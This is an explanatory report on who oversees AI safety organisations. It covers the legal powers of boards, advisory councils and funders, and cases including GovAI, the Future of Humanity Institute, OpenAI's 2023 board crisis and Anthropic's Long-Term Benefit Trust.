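# Whether boards, advisory councils and funders oversee AI safety organisations

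## What boards, advisory councils and funders are, and what counts as oversight

An AI safety organisation is a body whose stated purpose is to study, test or reduce risks from artificial intelligence. It usually has a governing board, which holds final legal authority over it. Many organisations also have an advisory council, often made up of well-known scientists or former officials, and most depend on a few large funders. These three groups differ in what they can do when an organisation's leaders make bad decisions, especially about what to research, although they can look much the same on a website that lists impressive names and logos.

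AI safety organisations include research nonprofits, evaluators, university centres and government institutes. A research nonprofit, such as Redwood Research in California, employs its own scientists and chooses its own questions. An evaluator tests AI companies' models, or examines their safety claims, from outside the company. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A university centre, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has a director and researchers but is not a separate legal entity, so the board above it is the university's, which also governs everything else the university does. A government institute is part of the state. According to its *About* page, Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within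 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has a chair and an advisory board, but ministers have final authority over it because it is a unit of a department.

One AI safety organisation can also fund another. METR, for example, lists the AI Security Institute among its funders.

### Voting, advising and paying

The members of a governing board are the people who can vote on its decisions. California's *Corporations Code section 5047* says that a person who cannot vote as a member of the governing body is not a director, "regardless of title". In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* counts anyone properly appointed to the body with ultimate authority over a charity as a trustee, whether the charity calls that person a trustee, a governor or a committee member. An organisation's governing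 documents therefore show who is on its board much more reliably than the titles on its website.

The board need not run anything itself. California's *Corporations Code section 5210* allows it to delegate management to staff, a company or a committee, provided that all corporate powers remain under the board's "ultimate direction". The board acts as a group, so one worried member can ask questions, vote against a decision and have the dissent recorded in the minutes, but cannot reverse the decision alone. In Minnesota, for example, a decision needs the votes of a majority of the directors who are present and entitled to vote, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Charity Board Members* adds that directors may not vote by proxy. Karnofsky observes in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that most members of most nonprofit boards are non-executive, meaning that they do not work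 for the organisation. This matters because an employee on the board is overseeing his or her own boss.

An advisory council usually cannot exercise the board's powers. The District of Columbia's *§ 29–406.25. Board and advisory committees* bars advisory committees from doing so, and the Illinois General Assembly's *805 ILCS 105/108.40* lets such bodies make recommendations but not bind the corporation. Even so, the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Advisory Board v. Board of Directors* describes advisory boards whose members attend every board meeting and join in the discussion, so that people lose track of who can vote. *Beyond the Board* (2019) collects exceptions to the usual rule, American state laws that let nonprofits put people who are not directors on committees with board powers, sometimes for a narrow function such as audit and sometimes more generally. An "adviser" on such a committee may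 have authority, and only the document that set up the committee will show whether they do.

A funder can renew a grant, decline to renew it, or attach conditions to it, but its funding does not give it a vote. The Charity Commission tells trustees to consider funders' views, but says that acting in the charity's best interests does not mean serving funders' personal interests. It has objected when a funder sought more control. Local Government Lawyer describes a case in which the Commission warned the trustees of a charity called Fairfield that a proposal would amount to a "take-over" by the local council. The proposal was eventually dropped. The Commission expects a public funder to control its money through the terms of a grant agreement and not to interfere in the charity's governance.

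Funders can still influence an organisation. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research directions. This is METR's own account, but it implies that the source of money affects the choice of research. A funder may also appoint someone to the board. That person then has a vote, but must use it in the organisation's interest. The Charity Commission says explicitly that trustees appointed by an outside body do not represent that body on the board.

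### The duties that come with a vote

Board members are fiduciaries, meaning that they hold power in trust for someone or something else. American regulators usually describe three duties. Care means acting in good faith and with the attention an ordinarily prudent person would give in the same position. *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop* (Sugarman, 2026), a presentation from the New York Attorney General's office, gives examples: attending meetings, making sure internal controls exist, helping to choose senior leaders and reviewing their performance. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interest ahead of one's own and that of one's family, friends and business associates, which is why New York requires every charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Obedience means keeping the organisation to the law, its governing documents and its mission.

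For an AI safety organisation, obedience looks like the most important duty, since it ties the board to the purpose of reducing risk. It is also the least secure. Some legal scholars deny that it is a separate duty, though Linda Sugin has argued that it is. Directors also have broad legal protection. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5231*, a director may rely on reports from staff whom he or she believes to be reliable, after reasonable inquiry where the circumstances call for it. Except in cases of self-dealing, a director who meets that standard has no liability, even for actions that "defeat a public or charitable purpose".

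Few people can enforce directors' duties. Sugin notes that the attorney general and fellow directors may sue over a breach, but donors and beneficiaries generally may not. A scientist who thinks an organisation has abandoned its mission can do little more than write to the attorney general.

Advisers and funders normally owe the organisation none of these duties, because the duties attach to power over its affairs. A council member who never reads the papers has broken no fiduciary duty, having had nothing to decide. A funder is spending its own money and can leave. (The trustees of a charitable foundation do owe duties, but they owe them to the foundation and its purposes, not to the organisations that it supports.)

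The law makes an exception for people who run a company from outside its board. *A company's directors*, the relevant part of the UK Companies Act 2006, defines a "shadow director" as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, excluding people who only give professional advice. Directors' general duties have applied to shadow directors since 2015, according to ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks*. But Witney finds that it is "actually quite hard" to become one, because the directors must habitually follow the person's instructions, not just seek their advice.

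Charity cases support this too. Stone King (2026) reports a tribunal's decision that Vladimir Potanin, the founder and sole member of an English charity, owed it a "single-minded" duty in both roles, which included resigning once he could foresee that governments might sanction him. He had also given the charity all of its money, about $100 million according to the judgment (The National Archives, *Vladimir Potanin v The Charity Commission for England & Wales*), but on Stone King's account the duty came from his formal roles. Stone King also mentions a second case, in which two founders who were formally employees counted as trustees in fact because of their controlling influence. An ordinary grantmaker, or a professor who lends their name and gives an occasional opinion, has far less control over an organisation than these founders had over their charities.

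### Five questions for judging oversight

Oversight here means that people can learn of a decision in time, have the power to change it, and are independent enough to use that power. No regulator offers a single test for this. The five questions below are this report's own working test, drawn partly from the legal duties and partly from the ways boards fail.

1. Does the body have authority over the decision?
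2. Does it learn of the decision in time, and from more than one source?
3. Has it the hours and the expertise to judge what it learns?
4. Is it independent of the people it oversees?
5. Has it ever changed anything?

In an invented example, a research nonprofit has spent three years working on methods for detecting whether an AI model is concealing its aims. In March the executive director drops the work and moves its six researchers to testing models for hacking skills, which is easier to fund. The board has five members, four of them non-executive, and meets every quarter.

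The board easily passes the test of authority, since three votes would restore the project. The advisory council fails it. The main funder has no direct say over the decision, though it could show its displeasure when the grant comes up for renewal.

Then the board fails the second question. It hears about the change in June, from one slide written by the executive director. By then four of the six researchers have resigned and the other two are well into the new work, so a vote to reverse the change would restore the project without most of the people who understood it. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, trustees should receive timely information, set the limits of delegated authority in writing, and keep high-risk and unusual decisions for themselves. Whether dropping a line of research counts as high-risk or unusual depends on what the trustees wrote down beforehand, and in the invented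 case they wrote nothing. The second question is also a stricter test than the law. A Californian director who relied in good faith on that one slide might well have satisfied the duty of care.

Board members cannot use information they do not understand. The board of a hospital in Schenectady, New York, had authority and, on paper, information about the employee pension plan. According to Sugarman, the recommended contributions to the plan between 1998 and 2006 came to about $15.2 million, and the hospital paid in about $3.2 million. The plan later failed, and more than 1,100 employees lost some or all of the benefits they had earned. The bishop who chaired the board was sure he had received the accounts, but he had not noticed the missing contributions. When the lawyers asked him when he had learned that the plan's assets had fallen in value after 2000, he answered "Today." Another member,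 a priest, had no training in finance and had not asked what his duties would be. Sugarman's office brought the case and he chose the excerpts, but the answers are the board members' own.

Research is harder to assess than a pension table. If the nonprofit's four outside members are a lawyer, an investor, a retired diplomat and a professor of machine learning, only the professor could tell whether the abandoned project was close to a result, and she may have ten hours a year for the board. Even if she sees the problem, the fourth answer is in doubt, because she was the executive director's doctoral supervisor and joined the board at his request. The Charity Commission holds that trustees who simply defer to others are not fulfilling their duties, but she may still be uncomfortable voting against a friend.

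The last question is about what the board has done, while the others are about how it is set up. A board that has even once delayed, amended or refused something the executive wanted has shown that it had the authority, information and nerve to do so. The lack of any such case is weaker evidence against a board, since the executive may have proposed only sensible things, or may have dropped bad ideas because it expected the board to object. Six years of unanimous approvals should still make an outsider suspicious.

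The advisory council in the invented case may do better than the board on several questions. One of its members hears about the change within a week from a former student on the team, and she knows the field well enough to see what the organisation is giving up, but she has no vote. Neither body can oversee the decision unless someone connects the council's knowledge with the board's authority. Adding the answers up into a score would therefore be a mistake, because a board with full authority would get partial credit for oversight even if it learned of nothing until it was over.

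### Advice, endorsement and management

Some activities, such as advice and endorsement, resemble oversight enough that organisations present them as oversight, perhaps without meaning to mislead. If a council member tells the executive director that he is making a mistake, she is giving advice, which he is free to ignore. If she says nothing and her photograph stays on the website, she is endorsing the organisation. Blue Avocado's *What is an Advisory Board and Should We Have One?* describes a nonprofit whose advisory council exists only as a heading over a list of names, which suits the organisation and requires little of the supporters. This is not improper as long as nobody mistakes the list for oversight.

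The opposite mistake is to confuse oversight with management. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office explains that directors must supervise and govern, but that the law does not require them to manage day-to-day activities. If the invented board began to choose experiments and assign researchers, nobody would be left to review how it used that control. To oversee the March decision, the board would have to hear the executive director's reasons, hear separately from the researchers, and then let the decision stand or send it back.

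Bodies also differ in what they oversee. Sugarman's two enforcement cases are both about money. One is the hospital, and the other is the National Rifle Association, whose chief executive charged it more than $600,000 for private flights to the Bahamas. The court found that the association's board and its committees had failed to supervise spending properly. Money and personal conduct leave records that auditors and attorneys general know how to read.

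An organisation's research agenda (the questions it chooses to study, their order, and those it leaves out) is formally just as much the board's business. The Charity Commission says that trustees should decide together what activities the charity will undertake, and that in larger charities they should set the strategic aims. The law limits that choice only loosely. The work must serve the charity's purposes, and the decision must be one that reasonable trustees could reach. METR's published mission is to find out what advanced AI can do, how dangerous that is and how well the safeguards work, and to make the evidence public. Studying whether AI systems conceal their aims would fit that mission, as would testing their hacking skill or dropping either project for the other. The Commission warns that a charity's legally binding purposes may be narrower than its mission statement, but an organisation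 of this sort has good reason to draft them widely. A board can therefore meet every duty described above without examining why its organisation studies one danger and not another.

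## Finding out what powers a board has and whether it can use them

An organisation's legal form determines which board has final authority over it. A charity, a company, a project inside a larger charity and a university centre can all be called an "institute", so the legal name and registration number are the place to start. Organisations tend to put these in small print at the foot of the website or on the donations page. An organisation without its own number usually belongs to a larger body, whose board is then the one to examine.

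The founding documents come next. In the United States these are the articles of incorporation (a "certificate" in Delaware) and the bylaws, which are the internal rules on meetings, votes and appointments. In England they are usually articles of association or a trust deed. From them a reader can write down who holds each of five powers:

1. dismissing the head
2. approving the budget
3. changing the mission
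4. appointing and removing board members
5. closing the organisation

Power over board appointments deserves the most attention, because anyone who can replace the board can choose people who will use the other four powers as asked. Many nonprofit boards elect their own successors. Others answer to legal "members", meaning people or bodies with a vote in the organisation itself. There may be very few members (Potanin's charity had one). Under the Companies Act, the members of a British company can remove a director by simple majority.

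A board needs someone else's consent to use some powers. An English charitable company, for example, cannot change its charitable purposes without the Charity Commission's approval, even if every trustee and member wants to. A founder, sponsor or parent body may also have a veto, sometimes in a clause that is mostly about something else. The amendment clause, which tends to come near the end of the bylaws, determines who can rewrite them and so reassign the five powers.

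### Where the documents are

An American nonprofit names its directors on Form 990, its yearly tax return, where it also states how many of them vote and how many are independent, and reports significant changes to its governing documents. It must also show anyone who asks its application for tax exemption, which normally includes its articles and first set of bylaws. Companies House, the British company register, publishes articles of association and directors' appointments and resignations for free. The Charity Commission's register lists trustees and accounts. For a university centre, the reader needs the university's statutes and a reply to a freedom of information request, which the university may not give.

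A commercial company has to disclose much less than a nonprofit until it sells shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Willison (2026) points out that, unlike a nonprofit, it does not have to file public documents with the tax authority every year. He found its certificates of incorporation only because Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, had obtained them from the State of Delaware and shared them.

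No general rule requires American nonprofits to publish their current bylaws, and many small ones have probably never thought to, so unpublished bylaws are poor evidence of a weak board. A refusal to share them on request is stronger evidence, particularly if the organisation cites its board as a reason to trust it. A reader who hasn't seen the bylaws can reasonably assume that the board has the default powers set by law.

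### GovAI before and after independence

GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) is a research nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It began inside the University of Oxford and left in 2021. GovAI's conflict-of-interest page describes three layers of governance. The director, Ben Garfinkel, had final authority within the organisation, set its direction and signed off on all sufficiently consequential decisions. An advisory board drawn from academia, industry, philanthropy and policy made recommendations. The trustees of Effective Ventures, a charity that acted as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, sat above both. As fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures lent GovAI its legal status while GovAI was setting up as an independent charity.

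GovAI wrote that it was committed to following the advisory board's recommendations, "although they are not yet binding". That promise had some value, because breaking it would have embarrassed Garfinkel in front of people whose goodwill he needed. But the Effective Ventures trustees, who had authority over GovAI and held all five powers on the list, did not make that promise. The director's authority also excluded decisions "more appropriately made" by one of the two boards. GovAI did not specify who would judge which decisions those were. In practice it was presumably the director, who would hear of most of them first.

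This arrangement has ended, and GovAI's 2026 team page lists a four-member Board of Directors and no advisory board. The directors are Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge; and Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of them is on the staff list, so all four appear to be non-executive. Allan Dafoe, the founder, who chaired the advisers while working at DeepMind, is now an affiliate without a board seat.

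GovAI is now a tax-exempt American nonprofit in its own right, with a British subsidiary. By default, its American board therefore holds the powers that Effective Ventures used to hold, and it can direct the subsidiary because the parent controls it. Some items on the list still depend on the bylaws: whether GovAI has members who elect the directors, how long a director serves, and whether any decision needs Garfinkel's consent. GovAI gives both registration numbers at the bottom of its team page, which is enough to request the American filings and look up the British ones. The conflict-of-interest page still describes the earlier arrangement in the present tense, so a reader who relied on it alone would have got all five answers wrong.

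### The Future of Humanity Institute and its host

The Future of Humanity Institute, the part of Oxford that GovAI left, was not a separate legal entity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded it in 2005 to study very large risks to humanity, including risks from AI. He was its director, but it belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and whether it could accept money.

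According to the closing notice on the institute's website, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy". Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, wrote in the institute's final report that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

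This account comes from the institute. Oxford has said only that the closure resulted from considering how best to organise its research, and it may have had reasons that it did not publish. Neither side disputes who had the power to close the institute. An institute that cannot hire or raise money will shrink until there is little left to close, so the faculty did not need to dismiss Bostrom or object to any research project. An outside supporter could not prevent this by offering more money, because the institute needed the faculty's agreement to accept it.

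For any university centre, the useful items on the list are who signs the staff contracts, who accepts grants, and whether the centre could take its grants and staff elsewhere. An advisory council at the centre controls none of these, however distinguished its members are. The same items are useful for the UK's AI Security Institute, where ministers take the place of the faculty.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

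The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had clear and very strong formal powers. In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company. The nonprofit's six directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, which the board did that month. The funder Open Philanthropy had once had a seat on the board. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped to design the structure.

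On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no example of what he had concealed. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. The four directors were Toner and McCauley, who are both now on GovAI's board; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

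The staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to TIME, the staff held valuable equity, and the dismissal seemed likely to wreck the company's valuation of over $80 billion. The board appointed two interim chief executives before it agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

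The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for the new board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made dismissal necessary. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the directors for acting on a short timetable, without warning the main people affected, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, still describes the dynamics of the episode as contested three years later.

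One reading is that the board was powerless all along. Its votes were valid, but the staff could leave together, and another company was ready to employ them. Toner and McCauley themselves argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had a personal interest in that conclusion, but the staff letter supports it, because no board can run an AI company with only the tenth of its staff who did not sign.

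The other reading is that the board had real power and wasted it. The directors might have collected their evidence, agreed on a successor who would stay, prepared Microsoft, and given the staff reasons to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Instead the first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, joined those calling for his return. The board had also long been short of information. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A board in that position has reason to distrust its chief executive but little evidence to persuade anyone else.

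Both readings are partly right, though the second better explains the speed of the collapse. A prepared board would have had a better chance, especially if Murati and Sutskever had held firm. It would still have faced employees with a lot of money at stake and an investor that could hire them, and nobody can know whether good preparation would have been enough. The directors did win some concessions. Altman came back without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation, and he regained the seat only after the review.

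Most AI safety organisations issue no shares, so their researchers have less to lose when a board dismisses the director, and in that respect a small nonprofit's board may be stronger than OpenAI's was. But twenty researchers can resign more easily than seven hundred, and a major funder who prefers the dismissed director can do what Microsoft did by paying for a new organisation. After filling in the five powers, a reader should ask who would take over if the board dismissed the director, which staff would stay and whether the next grant would arrive.

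### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from its authority to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this authority.

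Under the same memorandum, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Few boards have such an explicit power over a particular kind of decision. Normally, though, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses each model and recommends safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To overrule an approval, the committee therefore has to learn enough about the model early enough to act.

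Independence is the harder problem, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She still worries that the prospect of profits might sway directors. OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

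If the foundation replaced the whole commercial board tomorrow, the new directors would face the same pressure as in 2023 from the staff's equity and the investors' money, both of which have grown. The committee's narrower power to stop a single release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which a board can hardly threaten more than once. Hundreds of employees are unlikely to resign over a delay of a few weeks, and the committee can order one without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

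### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before 2023, designed a different structure. The company gave special shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose task is to choose directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the aim was a legal structure that could commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit. After the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

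To list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus. Two of its five share classes are important for control. The trust holds the only Class T share, which elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who form a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Neither share pays its holder anything. The public bought Class A shares, and Anthropic warns these shareholders in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

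Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can choose four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports in more detail that the trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. La Nación expects the founders to control that committee. This account is probably the better guide, because it explains why Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has this authority, and because the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found a complication over one of the trust's seats.

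The trust's control over the board helped to create this weak point. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, that control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such a company does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

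Suppose the trustees decided that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, should be removed. They could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would need a majority of the board, which is four votes. The trustees could fill three seats with people who agreed with them, while the founders' 50.1% would decide the other three elected seats. The seventh director could stay until the trust and the committee agreed on a replacement, and would probably cast the deciding vote if the two groups of directors disagreed. The founders would not be certain of a majority either, and every director would have a duty to use their own judgment, whoever had appointed them.

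Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can direct it on ordinary questions. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders if the founders cannot reach a majority. The arrangement begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. With three left, two could presumably still direct 50.1% of the vote. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may eventually matter more than it does now.

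#### Changing the trust

A power to appoint directors is secure only if the rules make it hard to take away. Before the listing, according to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an amendment that changed the trust needed a shareholder vote reaching a defined "Transfer Approval Threshold". Anthropic had previously described the shareholders' power over the trust only vaguely. The post maintains an earlier concern that the trust might be powerless, but counts finding nothing worse in the certificate as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

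Since the listing, amending the trust's share has required meeting its own conditions, separate from the ordinary vote. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several parties must agree. But thezvi thinks the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries votes on certain protections but no economic rights. Their voting power, thezvi adds, depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust would be weakest in a dispute like OpenAI's, with the founders and most of the staff on the same side. In such a dispute, the staff could vote instead of threatening to leave.

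The trust's powers also do not extend to the research and product decisions that the mission is about. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that Anthropic explicitly denies in its prospectus that the trustees have authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, so it has at least one indirect way to influence such decisions.

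| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seats it can fill on the company's board | All | Three of seven alone; a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Direct power to stop a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Financial stake in the company | 26% | None |

The foundation has broader powers than the trust, but the trust is more clearly separated from financial interests. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Neither body has faced a public test like the one in November 2023.

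### Who can enforce a board's duties from outside

When the board of an American charity fails and its members will not correct it, the main outside authority that can intervene is the state attorney general, who can sue directors, ask a court to remove them and, in extreme cases, ask it to dissolve the organisation. California's attorney general can also authorise another person to bring the case. The OpenAI memorandum is the best example in this field of what an attorney general can get without a trial. OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed to know that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object. It dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to both offices, and California then put the foundation's powers in writing.

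Few AI safety organisations will give an attorney general such a chance to intervene, because they don't have assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have no reason to ask for permission. Courts are also cautious. New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its spending. The judge refused in 2022, although the case against the association's executives continued.

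In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can open a statutory inquiry, freeze a charity's bank accounts, suspend or remove trustees and appoint an interim manager. In January 2023 it opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, GovAI's former sponsor, to examine the risk to the charity's assets and how its trustees were running it. The inquiry followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to some of the charity's funders. The Commission is not the main regulator of Oxford, which, like many English universities, is an exempt charity. A complaint about the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute would have gone first to the Office for Students, Oxford's main regulator as a charity.

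Neither kind of regulator has the same power over Anthropic, which is not a charity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the listing has greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. People without shares cannot bring such a case, even if an Anthropic model might harm them.

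Charity regulators are also poorly placed to correct a bad choice of research. Under the Charities Act 2011, the Charity Commission may not act in the trustees' place or take a direct part in running a charity, even if experts in the field think the trustees have chosen the wrong problem.

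## Tracing who sets the research agenda

People in or near a charity choose its research, because regulators will not. Asking them who sets the agenda seldom produces a useful answer, because several of them can truthfully claim a part in it. Following one project from the first proposal to the result works better.

David Manheim, the founder of ALTER, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy, biosecurity and technical AI safety, divides agenda-setting into four functions. Generating ideas means noticing what might be worth doing. Choosing means deciding which plausible directions to pursue and which to drop. Setting constraints covers money, scope, risk tolerance and protection of the organisation's reputation. Answering for the outcome means being accountable for whether the chosen path worked. One person may perform all four functions, or four people may each perform one without having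 agreed to.

| Function | What to ask about the project | Where the answer may be |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Who first proposed it, and to whom? | Early memos, the grant application |
| Choosing | What did it displace, and who decided that? | Work plans from before and after, board minutes |
| Setting constraints | What could the team not do, and who said so? | Budgets, grant agreements, contracts with AI companies |
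| Answering for the outcome | Who had to explain the result, and did anything follow? | The chief executive's review, reports to the board and funders |

The dates on these documents are as useful as the names. If an organisation advertised for researchers in April and its board approved the project in June, the board ratified a choice someone else had already made. It is usually hardest to find out what the project displaced, because organisations say less about the work they stop than about the work they start. An outsider can piece together some of this from job advertisements, published grants and gaps in a list of publications, but will need the organisation's help for the rest.

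### A board meeting at ALTER

Manheim has described a meeting of ALTER's own board that went well by ordinary standards. Most members came, and they had looked at the papers. He presented recent progress, funding, budgets and plans for the coming year. The members asked how work on standards would lead to any benefit, and some were sceptical about collaborating with organisations that did not share ALTER's aims. They also suggested a few related topics.

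But they did not set ALTER's direction. They reviewed the priorities Manheim proposed without weighing one against another, and nobody said ALTER had picked the wrong problem. Mostly they reacted to decisions already settled. Manheim was not complaining, and he doubts the meeting was unusual, since he sits on the boards of a few other small organisations.

Using his four functions, Manheim finds that he generates most of ALTER's ideas and makes many of the choices himself. Funders constrain him by paying for broad themes, such as AI policy or biosecurity, though he decides which grants to apply for. The board generally comments afterwards. He therefore has a lot of control without an explicit mandate to use it.

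He does not mind several people influencing the agenda, which he thinks often works better than a rigid hierarchy when information is patchy. He worries that nobody may be responsible for the outcome. Each person can explain why each step was reasonable at the time, and the organisation still ends up with an agenda that none of them chose. This is one founder's account of one meeting, and his board members might remember it differently. It is more believable than most such accounts because he is describing a weak check on himself.

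### Who should set the agenda in different kinds of nonprofit

Manheim argues that who should set an agenda depends on what the organisation is for. In a research nonprofit led by its founder, the hard part is working out which questions are worth asking. The founder sets the agenda because he or she is the one putting the information together, while the board checks for obvious mistakes and occasionally says no. A nonprofit that exists to carry out a donor's programme should take its priorities from the donor. In a hospital or a large humanitarian charity, where the mission is stable and failure is costly, the board and executives should have more say. A community centre should respond mainly to the people who use it.

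Manheim argues that trouble starts when an organisation copies its governance from the wrong kind of nonprofit, or never decides which kind it is. He developed this view with the help of a language model and supports it with general types of organisation, not a study of particular ones. He also moves rather quickly from who sets the agenda to who should. A founder who puts all the information together will end up choosing the research, but that doesn't show that the founder chooses well, or that anyone would notice if the choices got worse.

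AI safety organisations do not always fit one type. An evaluator does research but may also provide a service to the AI companies whose models it tests. If the service grows, the organisation may need a more active board than it did when it began.

### Karnofsky's case for a narrow board

Manheim partly followed the advice of Karnofsky, who wants boards to focus on a few duties and stay out of almost everything else. Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on its board and four others. He later joined Anthropic.

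In Karnofsky's view, the best way to get something done is to give it one owner, who has the power to make decisions and the time to pay attention, takes the credit or blame, and faces consequences if the work goes badly. A nonprofit board has only the power. Its members have other jobs and spend perhaps a few hours a year on this one, and it is often unclear what each is responsible for. A commercial board at least knows that it is supposed to make the company more valuable, but nonprofit directors may have only a vague mission statement and may disagree about what it means.

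Karnofsky says nonprofit board members have about zero accountability, because only the other board members can remove them. That is about right for a board that elects its own successors, but it slightly understates their accountability where legal members or a regulator can intervene.

He reserves four duties for the board:

- **Judging the chief executive**, which he considers its most fundamental job, since nobody else can reliably hold that person to account.
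- **Guarding its own powers**, for instance when the chief executive wants to sign a binding agreement with an outside party, move major activities to a body that the board does not control, or revise the mission statement.
- **Watching for irreversible risks**, such as a financial collapse, which replacing the chief executive would not repair.
- **Controlling its own membership**, without leaving the choice to the chief executive.

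Members may offer opinions on other matters, but the chief executive should feel free to ignore them. Karnofsky gives rough thresholds for the irreversible risks that deserve the board's serious attention: a financial decision that raises the chance of running out of money by at least ten percentage points, doubling or halving the workforce, and transferring about a third of the organisation's valuable assets elsewhere. The board should not usually intervene over "arguably bad uses of money". A poor choice of research could easily fit that description.

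Karnofsky's positions gave him broad experience of the subject, and he says that more than half of his opinions came from dealing with the boards of organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. His positions also shaped his perspective. If a board leaves research alone, the chief executive and the main funder have more room to decide the agenda between themselves, and Karnofsky names major funders among the people who might make good board members. His job at Anthropic came after the essay and cannot have shaped it, but it is a reason to check any newer advice from him about overseeing AI companies. He gives no real examples, presumably because he still had to deal with the organisations concerned, so readers have to take his generalisations largely on trust.

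### Whether boards should weigh research priorities

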